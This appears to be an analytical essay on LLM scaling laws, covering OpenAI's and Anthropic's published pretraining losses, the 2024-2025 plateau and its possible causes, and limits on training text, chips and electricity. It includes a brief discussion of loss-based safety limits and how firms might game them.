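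They also cite a theorem by Calude and Longo, which shows that chance can produce nearly all the regularities that could appear in a large dataset. For a string of just 1,024 bits, chance patterns outnumber real ones by about $10^{39}$ to one. But this ratio counts possible patterns and is little guide to which ones a network will learn. A network that relied on accidents of its training text would do badly on the unseen text that researchers use to measure loss. Spurious patterns may well slow the fall in loss, but the measured exponent already includes any such effect, so it can't be counted again.

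Direct measurements of uncertainty don't support the stronger version of the claim. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) found that larger LLMs were less uncertain about their outputs and better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) found a similarly regular fall in uncertainty in an image classifier as its training data grew. But Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, shows that each task has a ceiling on reliability, set by how much of the right answer can be worked out from the context. More context can raise the ceiling, but if the request is ambiguous, even a perfect model will sometimes guess wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes further and argues that larger models still hallucinate and reason badly, and that they do so with more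 confidence. Better calibration doesn't rule this out, since a model can be right more often and still be very sure of its remaining mistakes.

The forecast that reliability would take too much compute has already failed in one area, mathematics. In the fourteen months after Coveney and Succi published, the best model's share of wrong answers on FrontierMath Tier 4 fell about fortyfold. If error rates fell with compute as loss does, this would have taken $10^{16}$ times the compute with an exponent of 0.1, or about a billion times with an exponent of 0.178, and nobody had either. Post-training and longer reasoning must have caused much of the improvement. Software can check many mathematical answers, so the result may not carry over to messier jobs, like those in Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work. But the loss exponent is clearly a poor guide to error rates on tasks.

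### From loss to ability

Loss is an average over every token, including punctuation, and the tokens that determine whether a model can do something useful may be rare. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the decisive step in a calculation, and a new model gives the right token a probability of 90% where the old one gave it 1%. The model goes from almost always failing the calculation to usually getting it right, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045, about a fortieth of the reduction Chinchilla would get from doubling its compute.

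Small improvements can also have large effects on long tasks. If a model makes a fatal mistake on 2% of steps, and the steps are independent, it has an even chance of finishing a 34-step task. At 1%, it has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. If the rate of fatal mistakes fell in proportion to reducible loss, each doubling of task length would require 49 times the effective compute, which would take 14 to 20 months at recent rates of growth. METR's time horizon has been doubling every six or seven months. So either mistakes fall faster than loss, or training after the base model contributes a lot, and probably both are true.

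The comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla is a real but imperfect example. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's total loss was 1.97, little more than 1% below Gopher's 2.00, yet it scored over 7 points higher on MMLU. Its measured losses were between 2% and 16% lower, depending on the kind of text. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser and a slightly different mix of data, so the change in scale doesn't explain the whole improvement.

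The next fall in loss is not guaranteed to bring anything valuable. Kaplan and colleagues compared improvement in loss to economic growth, which can be smooth without revealing which technologies lie behind it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) argues that general performance improves predictably with scale, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in March 2022, and again in Fortune (2025), that the measures that had scaled were not the ones that mattered. He was right that a scaling law for loss does not prove progress towards general intelligence. But because loss and usefulness can improve at different rates, Coveney and Succi are wrong to infer that slow progress in loss must mean slow progress in usefulness.

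A firm considering a much larger training run can first use small experiments to forecast the loss of the finished base model, with some error. It can't tell from that forecast which new tasks the model will be able to do, or what customers would pay for them.

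## What the pretraining record shows, from GPT-4 to late 2026

In November 2024, journalists reported that the largest pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. For two years, outsiders had only rumours and benchmark scores to argue from. Then OpenAI published the losses of its base models back to GPT-3.5, which makes this the best-documented case of an apparent stall.

### The disappointment over Orion

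Orion was OpenAI's code name for the successor to GPT-4. The Information, a technology news site, reported on 9 November 2024 that staff who had tried Orion found it improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The site also reported that Orion might not be reliably better than GPT-4 at programming. Four days later, Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of the firm's own expectations and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus.

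Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and had been one of the best-known believers in scaling, told Reuters the same week that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told a conference that pretraining as we know it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall" in response to the reports.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Altman called it "a giant, expensive model" and warned that it wouldn't do especially well on benchmarks. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, the firm's standard model. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4.5 scores 137 on the ECI, below the 142 scored by o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier.

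The comparison with o1 made GPT-4.5 look worse than it was, because o1 reasoned before answering and GPT-4.5 did not. GPT-4o, which also answered without reasoning first, is a fairer comparison. GPT-4.5 scored about 7 points higher than the latest version of GPT-4o, as large a gain as GPT-4 had made over GPT-3.5, though all these scores are uncertain by several points. Price was the bigger problem, because GPT-4.5 did not improve on the models it was meant to replace by enough to justify what it cost to run. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which matched GPT-4.5's score at $2 per million input tokens, and announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers that summer.

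By August, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had made a more careful case for pessimism in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He pointed out that several training runs, including GPT-5's, had been much bigger than GPT-4's, and that none had brought a very large jump. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress had sped up, but not by much. He couldn't see whether the bigger runs had produced better base models.

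### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the firm's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training data. He wrote that publishing the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and the dates and scores come from Epoch AI.

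| Model | Released | Loss | Perplexity | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 128 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 147 |

The perplexities are low because code is much more predictable than ordinary prose. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.034 lower than GPT-4's. This drop was about two-fifths the size of the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so the reports of a smaller jump were accurate.

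Except in GPT-4.5, the loss hardly changed until GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, 33 months after GPT-4. OpenAI's best ECI score rose from 126 to 152 over the same period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, concludes that nearly all of the firm's progress in those years came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

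However, not every point on OpenAI's chart represents a new attempt at pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, as one would expect if OpenAI built both on the same base model. The AI Futures Project's family tree of OpenAI's models shows most of them as modifications of one another, which suggests that OpenAI often reused base models. Much of the flat stretch may therefore be repeated measurements of one base model, or of a few closely related ones. We can infer that OpenAI didn't release a much better base model in those years, but not how often it tried to train one.

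The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI has since reduced it to below 0.8. According to Pachocki's post, a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

The METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models on the chart, leaving an internal OpenAI model out of the fit. Until February 2026, the loss fell by 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach Pachocki's forecast range in about five or six months at the new rate, and in roughly three years at the old one.

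The factor of seven depends on the baseline, because METR's first line averages the quick fall in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the flat years that followed. From March 2022 to March 2023 alone, the loss fell by 0.08, so the 2026 rate is about twice OpenAI's rate when it was last making clearly better base models.

Release dates are also only a rough guide to when a firm trained a model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. If the firm has since shortened such delays, its recent models' release dates are closer together than the dates it finished training them, and the second line on the chart is too steep.

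### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, in Kaplan's reply to Pachocki. Its loss has also fallen over time, but the values can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. Each firm tests its models on its own code, and some code is more repetitive and so easier to predict. Their tokenizers may also split code into pieces of different lengths.

For these reasons only the slopes are comparable, according to oaoage's account of the post, and even they depend on how much of each firm's loss is irreducible.

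Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he has reservations about using it to set limits. Pachocki had proposed that firms agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan objects that loss misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. On the same index, o3 scores 149 and GPT-4.5 scores 137, although o3 has the higher loss. A firm can also change a model's loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. A limit on loss would also push firms towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

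Judging by the three Sonnet models, Anthropic also went at least eight months, from June 2024 to February 2025, without releasing a Sonnet with a much better base model. Eight months could be the gap between two large training runs, but that explanation is much less convincing for OpenAI's 33 months.

### Problems with the measurement

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the firm measured it. One of his objections is that the test consists of code, which developers have emphasised more in training recent models. The loss on code could therefore have dropped in 2026 without much improvement on anything else.

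Ivanov checked this with the 19 open-weight models in his comparison. He measured their losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, using only material newer than the models' training data, and found that the three losses correlated strongly. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't remove it. The models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and over such a wide range the larger ones will tend to be better at everything, so the correlation could be strong even if one firm had shifted its training towards code.

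The chart may also not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary, so it tends to cut text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If it produced 5% fewer tokens from OpenAI's code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.958 instead of 0.91, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a real improvement of nearly 6%. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden some progress in 2024, but it couldn't have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

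OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, but random error is probably a minor issue, because every model predicts the same text and an unusually difficult file raises all the losses together. The files' content may matter more. A model can't have learned about a programming library that came out after its training data, so newer models have an advantage on recent code. If OpenAI kept reusing old base models in 2024 and 2025, that advantage would have appeared suddenly when it replaced them. AI models may also have written some of the test code, which might be especially easy for newer models to predict.

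Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the whole pattern is an artefact, and the timing supports this. Journalists reported trouble with OpenAI's pretraining in 2024, two years before the firm published the chart, and the chart's flat stretch matches the timing of those reports. Measurement problems could more easily explain part of the steep fall since February 2026.

### Catching up after two lost years

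The simplest explanation for that fall is that OpenAI had trouble with pretraining, fixed it and caught up. The pseudonymous writer gw makes this case in reply to METR in a thread on the forum LessWrong (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in the previous two years. The Information reported in November 2025 that OpenAI was working on a model called Shallotpeat, partly to fix bugs in its pretraining.

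The dates fit reasonably well. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI could have fixed its problems, applied its accumulated research, and then used its spare computing power for a few overlapping runs, each bigger than the last. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, without claiming that it is certainly what happened, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

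We can check roughly whether two years of ordinary progress would be enough to lower the loss from o3's 0.902 to 0.76. The required multiple of effective compute depends on the irreducible part of the loss, or floor, which nobody knows for OpenAI's code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki's post lists the unknown floor as one of the measure's four weaknesses. The table uses three possible floors and the exponent of 0.178 from the corrected Chinchilla fit, which may not hold for code.

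| Assumed irreducible loss | Effective compute needed to go from 0.902 to 0.76 |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 times |
| 0.50 | 12 times |
| 0.65 | 105 times |

If effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year, it grows 100- to 900-fold in two years. So even with a high floor, OpenAI could plausibly have reached 0.76 just by catching up with the usual trend. The calculation doesn't prove that it did, only that no more unusual explanation is required. Much of gw's evidence is industry gossip and a company president's description of his own product.

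### New methods, or AI doing the research

OpenAI may also have discovered something in 2026 that made pretraining more efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, studied where past gains came from. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made pretraining about 44 times more efficient over six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

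On that record, a sudden leap from a new architecture or optimiser would be unusual, and better data would be a likelier cause. But the experiments used at most $10^{19}$ FLOP, about ten million times less than the biggest commercial runs. Patel and Han also think that new model designs have helped mainly by making large runs possible, because they prevent training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. If OpenAI's trouble was of this kind, a newly discovered method fixed it and allowed the firm to catch up.

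It would matter more if AI did much of the research. Most of the evidence that it did comes from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's view that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up since October 2025. METR cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain how to combine the evidence.

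In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got the boost from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's capabilities sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have been the cause. Whatever the cause at Anthropic, METR's measurements of capability there are only indirect evidence about loss at OpenAI.

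Pachocki's forecast is a small reason to doubt that research by AI caused the fall in 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. If AI had already produced such a burst at OpenAI, he would presumably have dated it to 2026.

### Which data would decide

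These explanations could all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about loss plotted against training compute, and about what happens next.

| Explanation | Loss against training compute | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement artefact | The bend shrinks or disappears on other test text | No particular pattern |
| Catching up | Models from 2026 are much further along the old curve, and somewhat below it if OpenAI also applied a backlog of research | The fall slows once OpenAI has used up the backlog |
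| New methods | Models drop below the old curve after a particular discovery | The fall slows unless more discoveries follow |
| AI-assisted research | The gap below the old curve keeps widening | The fall continues or gets steeper, at other firms too |

Raschka takes OpenAI's chart as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued, but would still like to see it redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. Compute is the most useful information missing from the chart. If GPT-5.2's base model used hardly more compute than GPT-4's, the flat stretch is little evidence about returns to scale, but if it used 50 times as much, either the method or OpenAI's use of it had gone badly wrong.

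To separate a backlog of old ideas from new ones, or human ideas from AI ones, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI first tested each improvement and who or what proposed it. Compute figures alone would not show this. Losses from abandoned runs would also help distinguish a firm that tried and failed five times from one that never tried. To rule out an artefact, someone outside the firms could test all their models on the same text and report the loss per byte, which does not depend on the tokenizer. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could put together a shared dataset fairly easily.

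Future loss curves may be harder to interpret. If firms agree to a limit on loss, their curves will flatten when they reach it, just as they would at a wall. Firms would also have a reason to make their models' losses look worse than they are. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. However capable it was, its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z.

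### A floor that OpenAI went through

In early 2025, someone with access to OpenAI's losses could have made a respectable argument that pretraining was nearly finished. When GPT-4.5 came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that each increase of 0.5 in the version number meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are then three evenly spaced points on a curve of the form $L = E + kC^{-a}$. Calling their losses $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$, we can solve for the irreducible loss:

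$$E = \frac{L_1L_3 - L_2^2}{L_1 + L_3 - 2L_2} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.876 - 0.91^2}{0.99 + 0.876 - 2 \times 0.91} \approx 0.85$$

By this estimate, no amount of compute could have brought the loss below 0.85, and GPT-4.5 was within 0.03 of that limit. Less than two years later, OpenAI had a model with a loss of 0.76.

The result was suspect even at the time, because such a curve fits three points perfectly whether or not it is the right one, and the exponent is 0.37, about twice the Chinchilla value. Treating the result as a property of LLMs would have been a larger mistake, because a fitted floor reflects the data, design and training problems of the particular models in the fit. If GPT-4.5 was a poorly executed run, the curve would bend too early and the floor would be too high.

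Sutskever was therefore right that results had plateaued at OpenAI, and on the firm's own test the plateau lasted almost three years. But this wasn't a limit of the method, because OpenAI got past it with models that it still pretrained and scored on next-token prediction. A true floor could be not far below 0.76, and a few more points on the chart won't be enough to locate it unless OpenAI also publishes the compute used for each model.

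## Whether text, computing power and electricity will run out

Even if the method keeps working, developers need text, chips and electricity to use it, and the largest training runs take more of each every year. Developers can buy more chips and power stations, but they can't easily buy more human writing. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, calculate that paying ten million people to type for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

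### How much text there is

The team, most of them at Epoch AI, started from Google's index, which they estimated at about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about four, so the index contains roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their full calculation, which allows for uncertainty in each of these figures, gives a median of 510 trillion. Much of this text is junk, and based on experiments in which filtering improved models, they assumed that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it. They then multiplied the result by up to five, because training a model on the same text more than once can still improve it.

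Villalobos and colleagues put the resulting "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate.

These figures come from a 2024 revision. The first version put high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. It assumed that about half of the good text came from books, scientific papers and similar collections. Later experiments found that carefully filtered web pages worked better than those collections, and that training on the same text a few times did little harm. The estimate rose about thirtyfold in two years, although the web had hardly grown. Another such finding could move the date again.

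### How much a training run uses

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their training sets, but the Chinese firm DeepSeek does. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the firm's largest model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about a ninth of the effective stock.

We can estimate how much training text OpenAI needs from the compute it uses. GPT-6 Astra took nearly $10^{27}$ calculations to train, according to New York Times figures relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: AI Loops 101*. If a developer follows Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run with compute $C$ needs $\sqrt{20C/6}$ tokens. Many developers use a higher ratio, which researchers call overtraining, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. The last column assumes that compute grows fivefold a year from September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra.

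| Tokens per parameter | Text needed for $10^{27}$ FLOP | Share of the effective stock | When a run would need all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58 trillion | 19% | Late 2028 |
| 100 | 129 trillion | 43% | Late 2027 |
| 2,000 | 577 trillion | 192% | Already past |

The first two dates match the 2024 forecast closely. The third row is puzzling because Patel and Han say that developers overtrain frontier models by up to 100 times, or 2,000 tokens per parameter. If developers overtrained the very largest models that much, the text would already have run out, yet OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026 than in the three years before. Either the largest models are much less overtrained, or developers have found other text.

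The ratio of training tokens to parameters also depends on which parameters one counts. DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. It trained on 21 tokens per parameter if one counts them all, which is almost exactly Chinchilla's ratio, and on 673 if one counts only those used for each token.

Running out of new text would not stop progress at once, because a developer could still make the model bigger. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens at the usual ratio of data to model size has a reducible loss of 0.023. Enlarging the model without limit lowers this to 0.010, the part due to limited data. Achieving the same reduction with unlimited text would take about 80 times the compute. Villalobos and colleagues also found that enlarging the model can match the gain from up to 100 times the compute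 before it reaches a plateau.

The same calculation suggests that the data wall might not limit models much, since 0.023 is only a seventh of Chinchilla's reducible loss. But it extrapolates the formula to 200 times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on, and the last few hundredths of loss may come from failing to predict rare facts and difficult steps of reasoning.

### Repeating the same text

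When a model reads a passage many times, it starts to memorise the wording and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) extended Chinchilla's formula with a penalty for overfitting. They found that beyond a certain point more repetition does harm, and the compute is better used on a larger model.

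Developers can reduce overfitting with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training. Lovelace's team found that strong weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Developers can also train several models and average their predictions, which is called ensembling. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined both techniques on just 200 million tokens and estimated that the standard method would need about five times as much text to do as well.

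The research lab Q Labs has taken this idea furthest. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, describe a law from a paper led by Ethan Baron:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(UR)^{\beta}} + P(R-1)^{\delta}(N/U^{\gamma})^{\kappa} - F N^{-\nu}U^{-\epsilon}R^{-\rho}(1-1/M)^{\mu}$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ the number of passes over them, $N$ the size of each model and $M$ the number of models in the ensemble. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The first three terms are the same as in the Chinchilla formula, except that the third counts repeated tokens as though they were new. The fourth term corrects for this. It is zero on the first pass and grows with more passes and with the size of the model relative to the data. The last term is the gain from ensembling, which is zero for one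 model and levels off as the ensemble grows.

To fit the law, the team trained transformers of various sizes on fixed datasets for different numbers of passes. They also saved several copies of the model during each run and averaged their predictions, so much of the ensemble needed no extra training. They found that the best weight decay rises steeply with both model size and the number of passes. With weight decay set accordingly, loss kept falling as they used more compute on the same text, and the best total number of parameters kept growing. At 16 times the compute used for fitting, their settings were still close to the best available.

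At 5 trillion tokens and $10^{29}$ FLOP, about a hundred times Astra's training compute, the extrapolated law recommends about 1.75 quadrillion parameters, summed over all the models in the ensemble. That is about 7,000 times as many as Chinchilla's ratio would give.

This extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments. Five trillion tokens is 100,000 times the 50 million in the example used to explain the weight-decay rule. A billion-parameter model making 100 passes over 50 million tokens would take about $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, and the extrapolation is to a budget roughly three billion times larger. A successful check at 16 times the compute is reassuring about the next factor of 16 but is little evidence about a factor of a billion. Other work on repetition is on a similar scale. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), for example, tests its theory on models with up to 170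 million parameters and at most 100 million tokens.

Researchers also disagree about the direction of the trend. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) derives that the best model size levels off on fixed data, because extra capacity eventually adds more error through overfitting than it removes. Vegesna's team argue that earlier laws predicted rising losses because their designers kept weight decay fixed as models grew. That could explain much of the disagreement, but only larger experiments would settle it.

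Even if the law holds, a firm might not want the result, because running 1.75 quadrillion parameters for every token would take about 36,000 times as much computation as running DeepSeek's largest model. A firm could train a smaller model to imitate the ensemble, though that model would probably lose some of the gain.

There is better evidence for the more modest claim that developers can get much more out of repeated data than they used to. In *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026) used one recipe for repeated data on three scientific datasets. The resulting models matched standard models trained on up to 56 times as much unique data for molecules, and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. But if compute grows fivefold a year, a run at Chinchilla's ratio needs 2.2 times as much text each year, so making the text go five times as far would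 delay a shortage by only two years.

### Synthetic text and model collapse

Models can write far more text than people can. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Training on such text risks model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output and writes text that is more uniform and less like human writing.

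When models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose a fact appears on average once in each training set. Even if a model reproduces every frequency perfectly, the next training set it writes will omit the fact 37% of the time by chance. A model trained only on a set without the fact won't learn it and can't include it in the set after that. Common facts survive longer, but the losses add up over many generations.

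This argument depends on each generation throwing away the human text. If developers keep it and add synthetic text, the rare fact stays in the training data. They can also discard bad output where a program can check it, as in mathematics and programming. Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data one of the most promising ways round a shortage, but were less sure it would help where answers are hard to check.

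Developers have since used a lot of synthetic text. It made up about two-thirds of the pretraining text for the largest K2 model, which did not collapse. The South Korean firm SKT also generated new training text for its A.X K2 model with "stronger open-source models", according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). This is partly a way of copying a better model's abilities, and the firm with the best model has no better one to copy. The success of firms behind the frontier is therefore weaker evidence that synthetic text will work for the leading firms.

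### Private text, books and other languages

Villalobos estimates that social networks and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens. Adding them to the indexed web would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows quickly. Much of this text is worse than ordinary web pages, rival companies control it, and people wrote their messages without expecting anyone to train a model on them. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* rejects claims by Elon Musk and Sutskever that human data has run out, and points out that almost all models have relied on the public web. Both sides can be right, because plenty of data exists that developers can't lawfully or practically collect.

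Some firms have turned to printed books for training text. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reported in July 2026 that AI companies were placing orders for 1,000 to a million used books, and that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. A million books of 100,000 words each come to about 125 billion tokens, less than half a percent of DeepSeek's training set. Firms presumably want the books for their quality, since even a million would add very little text.

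Text can also run short sooner in one language than in another. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. Images and video could help, but Villalobos's team estimated them at the equivalent of 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion tokens, respectively, and judged this too little to prevent a bottleneck.

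### Better text instead of more text

Developers can also choose their text more carefully. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data improved efficiency more than three times as much as better model recipes did. For 2019, they used OpenWebText, a dataset of about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public datasets drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to find the pages most likely to improve a model.

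This can support either side of the argument about a data wall. If developers made most of their progress by improving the text, and they can only filter a fixed web so many times, then they will lose a major source of progress. But the gain also shows how much more a model can learn from well-chosen text. Patel and Han also mention Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that AI researchers could speed up this work, since much of it is training small models on different datasets and comparing them.

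The result may not hold for models much larger than the ones Patel and Han trained. A small model has little capacity, so every bad page takes up room that a good one could have used. A large model has capacity to spare and may do better with a huge, mediocre dataset than with many passes over a small, excellent one. The researchers also had to rely on benchmark scores, which are noisier than losses, because loss on one test set isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different text. They did not test synthetic data, which developers hope to use to keep expanding their datasets.

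### Chips, and the end of multiplying budgets

The supply of AI chips is growing quickly, though more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Leading firms can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a bigger share of it, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they started with 25%, they would need every AI chip in the world after about three years if their use grew fourfold a year, or nearly eight years if it grew threefold. They also need many of these chips to serve customers, and Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

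The best-known projection for the end of the decade is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from August 2024. It assumed that compute would grow about fourfold a year and examined electricity, chip production, data and the unavoidable delays within a training run. It concluded that runs of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still judged the trends sustainable, but named investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

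GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Astra, released three and a half years later, took roughly fifty times as much, so the compute behind OpenAI's main models has grown about threefold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP in the middle of 2031. At fivefold a year, it would get there around the start of 2030.

Growth on this scale requires firms to multiply their budgets. Epoch AI estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic nearly $10 billion between July and September 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, and that this cost has been quadrupling each year. No firm can sustain that growth for long, even with patient investors, because three more years of it would bring the cost to about $2.5 trillion a year.

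Once budgets stop growing, compute can grow only as fast as chips improve. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so growth that would take six years at the recent pace would take 20 to 25. This is plausible because the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, which on a logarithmic scale is about a quarter of the pace of fourfold annual growth.

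Progress would continue, though more slowly. If compute grew by 40% a year and algorithms kept becoming two to six times more efficient each year, effective compute would still grow 2.8- to 8.4-fold a year. Halving the reducible loss would then take about two to four years, compared with one to two at recent rates.

Construction times could slow the growth of computing power even if firms can still afford to build. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that larger ones will take years. Meta's Hyperion site, for example, has a lead time of four to five years. If a firm waits for the results of one model before ordering a data centre ten times larger, compute grows 3.2-fold a year when building takes two years and only 1.8-fold when it takes four. There is no sign of this slowdown yet in the computing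 capacity of the largest site at any given time, which has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Electricity and local opposition

AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The capacity of the largest single site has been doubling every ten months. OpenAI's Stargate project should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, though only 0.3 gigawatts were running in April 2026.

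Those 9 gigawatts might not be enough for one run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, is planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts, with chips that can do about $10^{21}$ operations a second. They would do nearly $5 \times 10^{27}$ operations in four months at 40% of full speed. If chips become 40% more efficient each year until 2030, the run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would need roughly 14 gigawatts, or perhaps half that with less precise arithmetic. A firm could split the run across several sites. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, and has argued that power is less of a bottleneck in America than people think.

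Opposition from voters may be harder to overcome than engineering limits. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota (Capital B, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

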